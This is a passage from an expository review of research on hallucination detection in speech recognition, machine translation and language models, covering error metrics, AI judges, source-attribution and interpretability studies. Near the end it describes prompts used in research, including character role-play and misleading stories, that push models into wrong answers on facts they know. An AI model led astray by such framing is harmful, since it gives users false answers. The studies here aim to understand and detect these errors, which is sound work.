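The paper calls these figures raw agreement, but the 0.00 seems more likely to be a chance-corrected measure such as kappa, which is 0 when one rater gives every item the same label. In the six examples that the paper prints, the rule found no hallucinations and the annotator found five. A raw agreement of 0.00 would mean that the two never gave the same label, yet neither counted it as a hallucination when a recogniser turned "hungry action hippos fruit" into "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?".

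Every transcript in the sample had a WER above 60%, so the 30% threshold excluded none of them. The failure came from the thresholds for meaning or fluency. In one of the missed cases, the speaker said "ripped ocean jumper" and the output was "Thank you." A two-word transcript gives a language model little context for its predictions, so the transcript's perplexity may have been too high to count as fluent. Thresholds set on audiobooks didn't carry over to other speech, though different thresholds on the same scores might have done better.

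The two AI judges agreed with each other more than either agreed with the annotator. They may share tendencies that people don't have, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right.

The researchers then used GPT-4o mini to label the output of many speech recognisers on 13 sets of recordings. On simulated air traffic control, HuBERT had a word error rate of 50.0% and SeamlessM4T medium had 52.7%, but GPT-4o mini found hallucinations in 11.0% of HuBERT's transcripts and 50.7% of SeamlessM4T's. When it used more detailed categories, it labelled 91% of HuBERT's transcripts as phonetic errors. HuBERT only encodes the sound, while SeamlessM4T also has a component that generates text, so it has more opportunity to produce fluent sentences that nobody spoke.

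Some of the high WER on these recordings doesn't reflect actual errors. In one example, the reference spelled out "flight level two seven zero" and a recogniser wrote "270". The transcript's WER was 75%, but the judge found no error.

### Error scores on real speech

The sample with a WER above 60% can't show whether fabrications also occur in nearly correct transcripts. HALAS, the collection in which annotators marked words with no match in the sound, covers the whole range of WERs. To find difficult audio among about 57,000 segments, Barański and colleagues computed the WER between the transcripts from every pair of the seven recognisers, treating one as the reference. The 3,611 recordings in HALAS come from the segments with the highest average WER, so hallucinations are far more common in it than in normal use.

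Ranking the recognisers by WER gives a different order from ranking them by how many transcripts contain a hallucination:

| Recogniser | WER | Transcripts with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large v3 | 31.5% | 23.8% |
| CrisperWhisper | 41.1% | 21.4% |
| Whisper large v2 | 74.2% | 43.8% |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 110.5% | 30.4% |

Canary-1B-Flash looped more often than any of the others, which probably explains part of its extreme WER.

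The same mismatch appears among individual transcripts. The WERs of transcripts with and without hallucinations overlap widely, except above about 200%, where very long insertions dominate. Some hallucinations occur at a WER as low as 6.25%, or one error per sixteen reference words. Frieske and Shi's rule would discard such a transcript at the first step. BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, tends to be lower for hallucinated transcripts, but the two groups still overlap substantially.

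Barański and colleagues summarise each score by its AUC, as the semantic entropy study did. Here the AUC is the probability that a random transcript with a hallucination scores worse than a random one without. Most scores based on words, characters or meaning had AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8. Perplexity and the ratio of output length to reference length reached at most 0.62, so the hallucinations were often fluent and of normal length. A classifier that combined seven scores averaged about 0.83 and did just as well on output from a recogniser it had not been trained on.

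These AUCs probably overstate how well the scores separate fabrications from ordinary errors, because the comparison group includes correct transcripts. Suppose half the transcripts without hallucinations are correct and the other half contain mishearings. If a score always ranks the correct transcripts above the hallucinated ones, but does no better than chance at telling mishearings from hallucinations, its AUC is still 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

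Koudounas and colleagues designed separate scores for invented words, sound, grammar and meaning. Their score for invented words weights insertions most heavily:

$$\text{LF} = 0.5\,r_i + 0.3\,r_s + 0.2\,r_d$$

where *r*ᵢ, *r*ₛ and *r*꜀ₗ are the shares of inserted, substituted and deleted words. The sentence about chess "with magical stones" scores 0.19. If "They joined us for dinner" becomes "They came over to eat with us", the score is 0.38, twice as high for a harmless paraphrase. An annotator applying the HALAS rule might accept this order, since nobody said "came over to eat", but a reader who cares about the message would reverse it. The score for sound is more useful for recognising mishearings. It is only 0.04 when "went" becomes "bent", against 0.31 for the magical stones.

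### AI judges with the reference transcript

An AI judge can in principle apply the distinction directly instead of using a threshold. Following the method of *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Barański and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash the reference transcript and the output of Whisper large v3. The table shows *precision*, the share of flagged transcripts that contained a hallucination, and *recall*, the share of hallucinated transcripts that the judge flagged. F1 combines the two.

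| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30.1% | 62.6% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.0% | 35.7% | 41.6% |

The published accuracy figures imply that about 15% of these transcripts contained a hallucination. A detector that flagged every transcript would therefore have an F1 of about 27%, and the judges scored only slightly higher.

Some of the shortfall arises because the judges' instructions also count significant changes of meaning as hallucination, while the HALAS rule does not. The low precision still matters for the hallucination rates of HuBERT and SeamlessM4T, because the same judge produced them.

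Newer judges do better. A companion study, *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański et al., 2026), replaced the judge with Gemini 3.0 Flash and raised F1 to 49.3%. Adding a list of phrases that Whisper often invents raised it to 56.2%, and ten worked examples brought it to 58.7%. A simple classifier built on text scores still did slightly better, at 62.8%. Without the reference transcript, the judge fell to 32.8% and the classifier to 37.7%. A detector that used Whisper's internal activity did about as well as the text classifier without needing a reference.

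Jasiński and colleagues also found that all three detectors caught the same 39% of hallucinations, mostly invented phrases of several words. All three missed the same 12%, nearly all of which were single function words such as "was" or "The". These words are fabrications by the HALAS definition, but comparing two texts cannot reliably separate them from mishearings, because the reference can show that nobody said "was", but only the audio can show whether some sound suggested it.

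### Two peaks in the severity grades

Barański and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade the hallucinations in HALAS as minor, moderate or severe. Minor ones had little effect, moderate ones partly obscured the message or shifted its context, and severe ones contradicted or altered the meaning. Moderate hallucinations were the rarest for all seven recognisers. More than 38% of hallucinations were severe for Whisper large v2 and the two Canary models. Even for Parakeet, CrisperWhisper and Whisper large v3, whose hallucinations were mainly minor, more than 25% were severe. Barański and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are either harmless fillers or major disruptions.

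Having few cases in the middle of the scale could reflect either two kinds of error or the wording of the grades. Any altered meaning counts as severe and anything with little effect counts as minor, which leaves little for the middle grade. GPT-4o mini gave consistent grades over five runs, but it could have done so by consistently avoiding the middle grade.

Thirteen words and phrases, including "you", "okay", "thank you" and "yeah", appeared among the hallucinations of every recogniser. For Parakeet, the ten most common phrases made up 83% of the hallucinations. Many cases should therefore be minor, since an extra "okay" seldom changes the meaning. But many of the recordings are very short, and an invented phrase can easily replace the whole message in a three-word utterance.

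The peaks lie within fabrication, because GPT-4o mini graded only passages that annotators had already marked as hallucinations, excluding loops. It graded no mishearings, and looking for a gap between ordinary error and fabrication would require grading both on the same scale.

### A translation score that missed the worst output

Translation researchers have trained programs to imitate human ratings of quality. COMET compares a translation with the source and a reference translation, while COMET-QE uses only the source. Guerreiro and colleagues checked the translations each method flagged as worst against the professional translators' labels.

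COMET-QE flagged about as many of the ordinary errors as COMET did, but fewer than half as many of the hallucinations. It also found fewer than half as many hallucinations as a much simpler score, the average log-probability that the translation model gave to its own words. If hallucinations were just worse errors, COMET-QE should have found them too. It caught loops about as well as COMET but missed almost all of the fully detached translations, such as the sentence about friendly staff.

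This shows that a score can rank ordinary errors well and still rank hallucinations incorrectly. It is weaker evidence that hallucinations and ordinary errors differ in kind, because COMET, which also rates general quality, found more hallucinations than any other method. When a score can use a reference translation, hallucinations do tend to rank near the bottom. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that COMET-QE failed because the data used to train quality estimators contain few very bad translations.

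They also found that several methods usually flagged the same hallucination, while only one flagged a typical ordinary error. They take this as evidence that hallucinations are a separate category. But an extremely bad translation would also be flagged by more methods than a slightly bad one, so the severity view predicts the same pattern. The comparison also leaves out any hallucination that every method missed, because the methods selected the translations for labelling.

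Newer estimators share this weakness to varying degrees. *MetricX-24* (2024), which describes Google's quality metric of that year, reports that such metrics can't reliably detect fluent but unrelated translations. Adding a fairly small number of artificial examples to the training data helped. If a few examples can correct much of the weakness, it comes at least partly from the training data rather than from hallucinations being inherently undetectable by a quality score.

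*M²PO* (2025) tested two later estimators, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, on the HalOmi translations. Their results dropped by 11.6 and 10.8 points when the test included partial errors and omissions, while scores from large language models fell less. These estimators thus had particular trouble with fluent but partly wrong translations, whereas COMET-QE had failed on translations that were wrong throughout.

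Evidence from sign language fits the severity view better. In *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025), every metric fell steadily as the hallucinations became more severe. Some fall is almost guaranteed, though, because a fully hallucinated translation has less in common with the reference than a partly hallucinated one. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference, also dropped sharply for correct translations in slightly different words, so a low BLEU score can't show that anything was invented.

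A detector can be trained to check an output against its source. *Fact over Fiction* trained one on artificially corrupted translations from Sinhala, and it distinguished corrupted sentences from good ones with an AUC of 0.970. When the researchers removed the Sinhala source or replaced it with another sentence, the AUC fell to chance, so the detector wasn't just recognising odd English. But the corruptions included wrong names and numbers, so the detector learned to recognise unfaithful translations without learning to separate mistranslation from invention.

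### Answers as points on a sphere

Scores that compare a language model's answer with a reference text can miss even plain reversals of fact. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026), in *ReFACT*, altered 1,001 answers from a science forum, for example by changing "DNA" to "RNA" in a sentence about copying errors in cells. In a preliminary test, BERTScore, one such score, stayed above 0.85 for plausible answers that reversed the facts. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had an F1 of 0.67 when judging answers one at a time and 0.53 when comparing the true and altered versions side by side.

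Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, tries to predict which false answers a text score can detect. A program called a sentence encoder turns each question and answer into a point on a sphere with hundreds of dimensions. Its training places texts with similar words and subjects close together, whether or not they are true. Marín distinguishes three types of hallucination by where the answer lies:

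- An *unfaithful* answer lies closer to the question than to the document supplied with it.
- A *confabulation* lies outside the region of plausible answers to the question. One example describes the gene-editing tool CRISPR as correcting the folding of proteins.
- A *factual error within the frame* lies inside that region, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

To detect confabulation, Marín takes the direction from each question to its answer in a set of verified pairs and averages these directions. A new answer's score is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the average. Marín predicts that the directions of confabulated answers will differ from the average, but that the score will not separate an ordinary error from a correct answer, such as "Sydney" from "Canberra" when the question asks for Australia's capital.

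The prediction about errors within the frame held on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, each paired with a true answer and a popular misconception. The score had an AUC of 0.535, which is not clearly different from chance. Plain similarity to the question did worse than chance, at 0.365, because the misconceptions were closer to the questions than the true answers were. A trained classifier reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style, since the true answers are longer and more hedged.

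For confabulation, Marín had one non-expert answer 212 questions on nine subjects from memory, inventing whatever they didn't know. Each invented answer had a correct counterpart of similar length. A simple test checked which of the two was closer to the question, so guessing would be right half the time.

| False answers | Detected, depending on the encoder |
|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT for the HaluEval collection | 88% to 97% |
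| Invented by a person for the 212 questions | 69% to 78% |
| Written by a language model for the same 212 questions | 73% to 76% |

Marín concludes that the high figures for HaluEval mostly reflect traces left by asking a model to write falsehoods. The last row counts against that explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote falsehoods on request, and they were about as hard to detect as the person's. Something else probably makes HaluEval's falsehoods easy to detect. Either way, a score that does well on HaluEval may do much worse on other fabrications.

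In the latest version of the paper, from May 2026, detection also varied by subject. It was 87.8% for questions about how something in the world works but only 56.9% in technical subjects where answers follow a template, such as programming. Marín reports that an average direction learned in one subject transfers to others if the confabulations clearly differ in meaning from correct answers, but not if the data mix confabulations with errors inside the frame. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) found a similar limit for other geometric scores, which responded more strongly to more severe hallucinations but lost accuracy when the subject changed.

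The uneven results suggest that the geometry doesn't measure invention. The same person made up all 212 false answers in the same way, yet they were detectable in only some subjects. In one of Marín's examples, an answer about an American retirement account contains a made-up 15% tax on withdrawals and made-up compulsory payments from the age of 65. It is a fabrication by any ordinary standard, but it uses the vocabulary of a correct answer, so it is right beside one on the sphere. The CRISPR answer is easier to detect because it uses words from another part of biology.

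## Whether translation and speech models work differently when they fabricate

A text score can show that an output has little in common with its source, but not how the system produced it. Most translation systems and speech recognisers have two parts, an *encoder* that turns the source into lists of numbers and a *decoder* that writes the output one token at a time. The decoder chooses each token using the encoded source and the *prefix*, the output so far. If it used only the prefix, it would work like a language model continuing a text.

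This suggests the hypothesis that the system produces fabrications and ordinary errors differently. In a fabrication, the decoder stops using the source and continues from the prefix, while in an ordinary error it uses the source badly. The sentence about the friendly staff would then be a likely continuation of "The", and "Munich" would be a failed attempt at "Nürnberg". If the hypothesis is right, the source should have less influence on fabrications than on ordinary errors. A study that compares fabrications only with correct output can't test this, because any difference it finds might be common to all errors.

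### Measuring how much the source contributes

Nearly all these systems are transformers, in which components called *attention heads* assign weights to tokens and mix information from them. Guerreiro and colleagues found translations for which most of the weight fell on the marker that ends the source sentence, and almost all of them were correct. Earlier researchers had often read the weights as a record of how a system used the source, and several had taken this pattern as a sign of hallucination because the marker carries little information about the content.

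Attention weights don't show how information from the prefix can bypass the heads that read the source. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, found that more of the prefix gets through when these heads put weight on the end marker or the final full stop. A high weight on a source token can therefore mean that the source has less influence on the output.

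Attribution methods divide the responsibility for each predicted token among all the tokens that came before it. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a method called layerwise relevance propagation. It starts from the score of the predicted token and works backwards. At each layer it splits a unit's share among the units that fed it, so that the total stays the same. At the end, the shares of the source tokens *x*ᵢ and the prefix tokens *y*ⱼ in predicting token *t* add up to 1:

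$$\sum_i R_t(x_i) + \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j) = 1$$

ALTI+, a method from Ferrando and colleagues, works forwards through the model's layers. The output of an attention layer is roughly a sum of vectors, one from each token that feeds it. The closer a token's vector is to the sum, the larger the share that token gets. Multiplying these shares through the layers gives each input token's share in the prediction.

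To score a whole translation, researchers add up the source shares for each output token and average the totals. Suppose a system translates "Die Katze schläft" as "The cat sleeps", with these invented shares:

| Output | Die | Katze | schläft | Prefix | Source total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | none yet | 1.00 |
| cat | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| sleeps | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

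The average is 2.50 / 3, or 0.83. If the output is "The staff were friendly" and the source totals are 1.00, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the average is 0.40. "The cat sneezes" could have the same shares as the correct translation, because a share measures how much the source influenced a word, not whether that influence was good.

An average can also hide a short invention. If the translation is "The cat sleeps very well" and the last two words have source totals of 0.30, the average is still 0.62. Voita and colleagues found that the source share normally falls as the prefix grows, so a moderately low average needn't mean anything is wrong.

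### Source shares of hallucinations and ordinary errors

Voita and colleagues fed their translation model the beginning of an unrelated sentence as if it were the model's own output. The source share dropped at every later position, even when the false beginning was a single token. Ferrando and colleagues also found low source shares in hallucinations they had induced. Both results show how a decoder behaves after a forced bad start, but the sentence about the staff did not arise that way.

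Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, were the first to test the idea on natural hallucinations. They took the 3,415 German–English translations that Guerreiro and colleagues had collected and computed ALTI+ shares for them with the model that had produced them. They count 323 hallucinations and 1,044 less severe errors, while Guerreiro and colleagues count 294 and 1,073. Both pairs total 1,367, so 29 translations seem to have been reclassified from less severe errors to hallucinations, although both papers use the same taxonomy.

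The table compares the source share with three other scores. The precision figures are for a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the hallucinations.

| Score | AUC, all hallucinations | AUC, fully detached | Precision, all | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source share | 0.849 | 0.987 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| Model's own log-probability | 0.830 | 0.935 | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| LaBSE, similarity in meaning to the source | 0.917 | 0.985 | 25.9% | 70.3% |
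| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 0.661 | 14.2% | 6.0% |

Flagging every translation would give a precision of about 9.5% for hallucinations overall, so the source share's 12.5% is slightly better. For full detachment, flagging every translation would give about 3.5%, compared with 67.4% for the source share.

The comparison group for these AUCs mixes correct translations with ordinary errors, which make up about a third of it. This hardly matters for full detachment because the AUC is so high. Even if every wrongly ranked pair involved an ordinary error, the AUC against ordinary errors alone would be at least 1 − 0.013 / 0.32, or about 0.96. For hallucinations as a whole, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only about 0.55.

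When Dale and colleagues plotted the scores by type, ordinary errors had much the same source shares as correct translations, while fully detached translations had far lower ones. This is the best direct evidence for the hypothesis. A model that writes the wrong city apparently uses the source about as much as one that writes the right one.

Scores for source use among the strongly detached translations, such as the one that kept Stockholm and invented a hotel, had two peaks, one resembling full hallucinations and the other ordinary errors. A smooth scale from error to fabrication might have produced a single peak in between, so the two peaks suggest a real division within a class that human annotators find hard to apply. But Dale and colleagues point out that the division may only separate translations with many invented words from those with few. The model's log-probability also had two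 peaks, so the division may not be specific to source use.

Hallucinations also tend to be less stable than other translations. Guerreiro and colleagues used dropout, which switches off random units in the network, to produce ten more translations of each sentence. The new versions tended to differ more from the original translation when the original was a hallucination. The researchers then replaced 200 low-confidence translations with the versions that COMET-QE rated best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to a third of its previous level. They attribute most hallucinations to "bad luck" during generation.

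Resampling also corrected most of the ordinary errors in that sample, so a mistake that disappears on resampling isn't necessarily a fabrication. Fully detached translations, the clearest fabrications, were the hardest to repair. They therefore seem to depend less on chance than the rest, perhaps because they reproduce long stretches of the training data.

### Hallucinations with a normal source share

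The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from Xu, Agrawal and colleagues' *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023). They provoked hallucinations in an English–Chinese model by misspelling or capitalising words, or by inserting a token at the start. In one case, a few typing errors in a passage about Republicans Abroad changed the output from a good translation to a notice about website administrators' right to delete comments.

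Across 2,200 such cases, the source's share, measured by relevance propagation, was slightly larger in hallucinations than in normal translations, by about 0.1. Xu and colleagues conclude that the idea of a low source contribution "does not hold on actual hallucinations". The end marker made up almost the same part of the source contribution in both, at 10.8% in hallucinations and 11.2% in normal translations.

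The pattern of contributions did change. In the hallucinations, a few source tokens near the beginning of the sentence contributed most, and their contributions stayed nearly the same from one output word to the next. In a normal translation, the largest contributions move along the source sentence as the translation advances. Xu and colleagues measure this with the cosine similarity between the contributions at neighbouring steps. Suppose three source words contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to one output word and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the next. The similarity is 0.17 / 0.66, or about 0.26. If the contributions are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 both times, the similarity is 1, although the source's total contribution is the same in both cases.

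They then trained a very small classifier, mainly on this measure, and tested it on unaltered sentences from TED talks and EU legislation. Three annotators had labelled the translations, and the comparison group again included ordinary errors.

| Classifier | AUC, English–Chinese | AUC, German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.965 | 0.914 |
| Without the measure of static contributions | 0.800 | 0.766 |
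| Attention weights in place of attribution | 0.686 | 0.701 |

Nearly half of the English–Chinese comparison group was incomplete, unfaithful in places or hard to understand, so the AUC against those faulty translations alone must be at least about 0.93. For German–English, the lower bound is only 0.75.

The classifier's false alarms were most common for incomprehensible translations whose phrases still matched the source. It also missed some outputs that annotators had labelled as detached hallucinations. In one, a clause about the condition of goods sent for exhibition ended with "in which you will be exclusive". Xu and colleagues think such cases come from mistranslating a long stretch of rare words, not from a breakdown during generation. If so, readers can mistake a large but ordinary error for fabrication.

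The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues used a different attribution method and measured the total source share only on provoked hallucinations, and many of their cases contained loops. Dale and colleagues found the lowest shares in fully detached translations of unaltered text. Both results fit the weaker hypothesis that the decoder no longer follows the source word by word, whether or not the source still contributes much in total.

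HalOmi, which covers 18 translation directions, is a harder test. Dale and colleagues used it to test a detector that measures how abnormal a translation's attention pattern is. The detector had worked well on German–English but was close to chance across the 18 directions. This is stronger evidence against attention weights as a measure than against the hypothesis. The attribution-based source share did better than attention, but on average it didn't beat the model's log-probability. HalOmi includes hallucinations of only one or two words, which can barely change an average over the whole translation.

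The source share measures how much of each output word comes from the source. A variant that measures how much the translation used each source word found omissions better than any other method in the comparison. Many researchers class omissions as ordinary errors, but here they appear inside the system as unused source words, so failing to use the source is not unique to fabrication.

The way researchers chose the translations complicates all these comparisons. Guerreiro and colleagues chose theirs with ten detectors, including the log-probability and attention measures they later tested. Part of HalOmi was chosen in a similar way, using log-probability, LaBSE and the source share. A detector used to choose the data adds both its false alarms and its correct detections, so the bias can go either way, but hallucinations that every detector missed will mostly be absent. The source share was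 not used to choose the German–English data, which makes its good result there more credible. The attention detector that failed on HalOmi was not used to choose HalOmi's translations, so the dataset may lack some hallucinations it would have caught.

Large language models that translate usually have no separate encoder, and the source sentence is only one part of the prompt. Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, gave such models five sample translations before the sentence to be translated. In one case the model Tower copied the translation from the first sample, and the source sentence contributed only about a quarter as much to the output as that sample did. The hypothesis predicts this low source contribution, but the model was copying from another part of its prompt, so it wasn't continuing freely as a language model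 either.

### Speech recognisers and noise

Researchers who look inside speech recognisers have mostly used recordings without speech. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 8,732 short clips of city noise. The model produced text for 99.97% of them, and for more than half, the text was just "so". Each decoder layer has 20 numbered attention heads, and the researchers silenced the heads with the same number in every layer, one number at a time. Silencing them reduced the rate of invented text for eight of the numbers and raised it for the other twelve.

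Silencing heads 1, 6 and 11 together cut the rate to 24.1%, but errors on real speech rose. The researchers then restored the heads and retrained only those three on noise paired with empty transcripts.

| Version of Whisper | Noise clips with invented text | WER, clear speech | WER, difficult speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three heads silenced | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
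| Three heads retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |

Wang and colleagues describe retraining three attention heads in Whisper large-v3, but they retrained the heads with those three numbers in each of the model's 32 decoder layers, or 96 heads in total. Heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection, so the study doesn't trace fabrication to a small part of the model.

Retraining Whisper removed most of its inventions on noise but left its error rate on speech almost unchanged, which is some evidence that inventions on noise and errors on speech have different causes. But the study checks only whether Whisper outputs text or nothing on the noise clips, and it reports only a total word error rate for speech. The retraining may have just trained Whisper to output nothing when nobody is speaking, which wouldn't explain how a passage about Annabel replaces a sentence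 about Captain Lake.

In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) changed the encoder instead. They averaged its internal activity separately over noise clips that did and didn't produce hallucinations, and took the difference between the two averages. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activity while Whisper ran, a method called *steering*. A second version broke the activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once, and adjusted the features that best predict hallucination. This version lowered the hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3% for Whisper large-v3 and from 72.6% to 14.1% for a smaller model, but slightly increased errors on real speech.

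The difference is present in the encoder before the decoder produces any text, which is hard to reconcile with a hypothesis about the decoder. However, the comparison doesn't include ordinary errors or use human labels. A clip counts as a hallucination if it gets past Whisper's own filter for silence and low confidence. The features may partly distinguish noises that resemble speech from noises that don't.

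### Speech recognisers and real speech

In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) studied Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, two language models that accept sound. In a correct transcription, some attention heads move steadily through the audio as the text advances. In one Voxtral hallucination, the attention returned to the beginning of the audio and did not shift to the earlier text. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation, where a few words near the start of the source dominated throughout.

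On recordings from the European Parliament, a classifier built on such patterns detected hallucinations better than measures of the model's uncertainty did. For Voxtral, it scored 0.67 against 0.44 on a metric that summarises precision and recall. The advantage disappeared on telephone calls, where the version for Qwen flagged 76% of the transcripts, though about 21% were labelled as hallucinations.

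This study does include ordinary errors, but its labels don't cleanly separate them from fabrications. It counts a transcript as a hallucination if the word error rate and a score for changed meaning add up to more than 0.7. Milder errors are therefore grouped with correct transcripts, and a severe enough mishearing counts as a hallucination. The rule also missed more than half of the hallucinations in the 1,950 transcripts that people had labelled. The classifier learned to predict severe errors, so its success doesn't show that fabrications work differently.

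The most direct study of ordinary mishearing is *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025), which tested Whisper on 700 artificial recordings in which a speaker says something unexpected, such as "white lice" where "white rice" would fit the context. Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 cases. The researchers then replaced part of the model's internal activity with activity recorded while it processed white noise. In 136 of the 153 cases, at least one replacement restored the spoken word, and replacements in the encoder alone did so in 130.

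Mistaking "lice" for "rice" is an ordinary error by every definition based on sound. But it happened because the context outweighed what the speaker said, which closely resembles the process that, under the hypothesis, occurs only in fabrication. The two may differ in how much the context determines, from the choice between two similar words in a mishearing to whole sentences in a fabrication.

Another of their experiments is consistent with that. They skipped the last layers of Whisper's encoder, so the decoder received partially processed sound. A speaker said, "Yes, I need repose. Many things have agitated me today", and went on for another sentence. When they skipped the layers after the 26th, Whisper produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." The beginning follows the audio, and the rest is a fluent continuation.

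Repetition loops seem to have a narrower cause. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 recordings that made Whisper repeat itself. Changing one layer of the decoder's cross-attention, which links it to the audio, stopped 76% of the loops, and changing just one cross-attention head in another layer stopped 78%. Changing the decoder's attention to earlier text had no measurable effect. In these recordings, the fault was in the decoder's link to the audio, although a loop looks like the decoder getting stuck on its own earlier output.

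Glazer and colleagues also report that a simple classifier could detect hallucinations from the decoder's activity with 93.4% accuracy. But they compared the 200 transcripts with the highest WER with 150 perfect ones, so the classifier may have been detecting bad transcripts in general. Another classifier separated speech from noise perfectly in many decoder layers, even though Whisper had transcribed the noise as words. Whisper can therefore invent words for noise even when its decoder carries the information that nobody is speaking.

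### Mismatched pairs in the training data

Translation systems learn from pairs of sentences, and some pairs collected automatically from the web don't belong together. Raunak and colleagues tested whether particular mismatches cause particular failures. They trained German–English models on 160,000 sentence pairs plus 21,000 mismatched ones in four patterns, and examined the translations of 21 chosen sentences. Frieske and Shi used the same patterns for speech, with mismatched pairs equal to up to 16% of the training set.

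| Mismatched pairs | Translation | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different sources, different outputs | 7 of 21 translations were hallucinations, none copied | New inventions, especially after noise |
| Different sources, the same few outputs | 9 of 21 were hallucinations, mostly exact copies of a repeated output | Mostly copies of a repeated transcript |
| The same few sources, different outputs | 16 of 21 were loops | Little change |
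| The same few pairs, repeated | The model learned the wrong translations by heart | Loops after noise |

How a translation model fails depends on how its training data pairs sentences with translations. A model that sees one sentence paired with a thousand unrelated translations can't learn any of them, so it produces common phrases such as "has been in the past". If a single translation is paired with a thousand different sentences, the model learns to produce that translation even for sentences it has never seen. These failures didn't show up in the usual quality score. On ordinary test sentences, the baseline model scored 33.65 and the four others scored between 33.26 and 34.03.

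The same patterns had weaker effects in the opposite direction, English to German, with 10 loops and 2 copies among the 21 sentences. Loops also had different causes in speech and translation. Frieske and Shi write that their speech result matches the earlier translation one, but their loops came from repeating the same training pairs, while those in translation came from giving the same sources different outputs. So the link between a training fault and a type of fabrication varies between systems.

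Correct training pairs can also cause hallucinations if a model memorises them. Raunak and colleagues counted a sentence as memorised if the model translated it much worse without it in the training data. They put a common word in front of each source sentence and checked whether the translation changed completely. It did for 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences and 1 of 100 others. With a stricter measure of memorisation, based on exact matches, the figures were 8 and 4. The memorised sentences also had more fixed attention patterns, like the static contributions that Xu and colleagues found in hallucinations.

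In Frieske and Shi's experiments, noise before the speech made the model trained on all-different pairs hallucinate more but left its number of sound-based errors about the same, whereas noise throughout a recording increased sound-based errors without noticeably affecting hallucinations. This is what one would expect if the two kinds of failure had different causes. However, the categories depend on Frieske and Shi's thresholds, which failed to match human labels on other speech.

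## Whether language models represent ignorance and slips differently

Source attribution doesn't work for a chatbot that answers from memory, so researchers look for signs of whether the model had learned the fact. They hypothesize that a model's internal state when it lacks a fact differs from its state when it has learned the fact but answers wrongly. If so, an observer could tell an *error of ignorance* from a *slip* by examining that state.

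The rephrasing test makes a similar distinction using only the model's outputs, by checking whether any wording produces the right answer. For errors that no rewording fixed, Kim and colleagues found internal signals more informative than the model's output, so the model may hold information about these errors that its output doesn't show. Researchers usually look for such information with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Most probes separate right answers from wrong ones, so they can't test the hypothesis, which requires separating slips from errors of ignorance.

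### Provoking slips

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, made those piles for three open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They started from 30,000 questions from each of two trivia collections and went through three steps:

1. They showed the model three worked examples and asked each question six times, once taking the likeliest word at every step and five times with some randomness.
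2. If none of the six answers contained the reference answer, they counted the model as lacking the fact. If all six did, they counted the model as having it. They dropped the 5% or so of questions in between.
3. They asked the questions the model could answer again, with a prompt that might lead it astray. A wrong answer at this point counted as a slip.

The knowledge test is fairly stable. Changing the examples, the randomness or the number of attempts left about 93% of the labels unchanged on average, though agreement fell to about 80% when the model saw no worked examples.

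Four kinds of prompt provoked slips. The ranges cover the three models and both collections.

| Prompt | Slips, as a share of facts the model had |
|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual and precise | 4% to 12% |
| A character, such as a grandmother or a bartender, asks for help with hard questions | 4% to 13% |
| A misspelled story about Bob, a weak student who only needs to pass a test | 4% to 14% |
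| Three other questions with wrong answers | 11% to 24% |

Llama, for example, normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but gave the Arctic fox after an instruction to be accurate. The last prompt produces the most errors of this kind, but they are the least convincing as slips. A model that has just read that the capital of France is Berlin may simply be continuing the pattern when it gives another wrong answer.

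Simhi and colleagues then took 500 errors of each kind and asked the questions again, with a request for entirely factual answers at the start. The request fixed 9% to 51% of the slips, depending on the model and the prompt, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the errors of ignorance. As with the rephrasing test, part of that gap follows from how the groups were defined.

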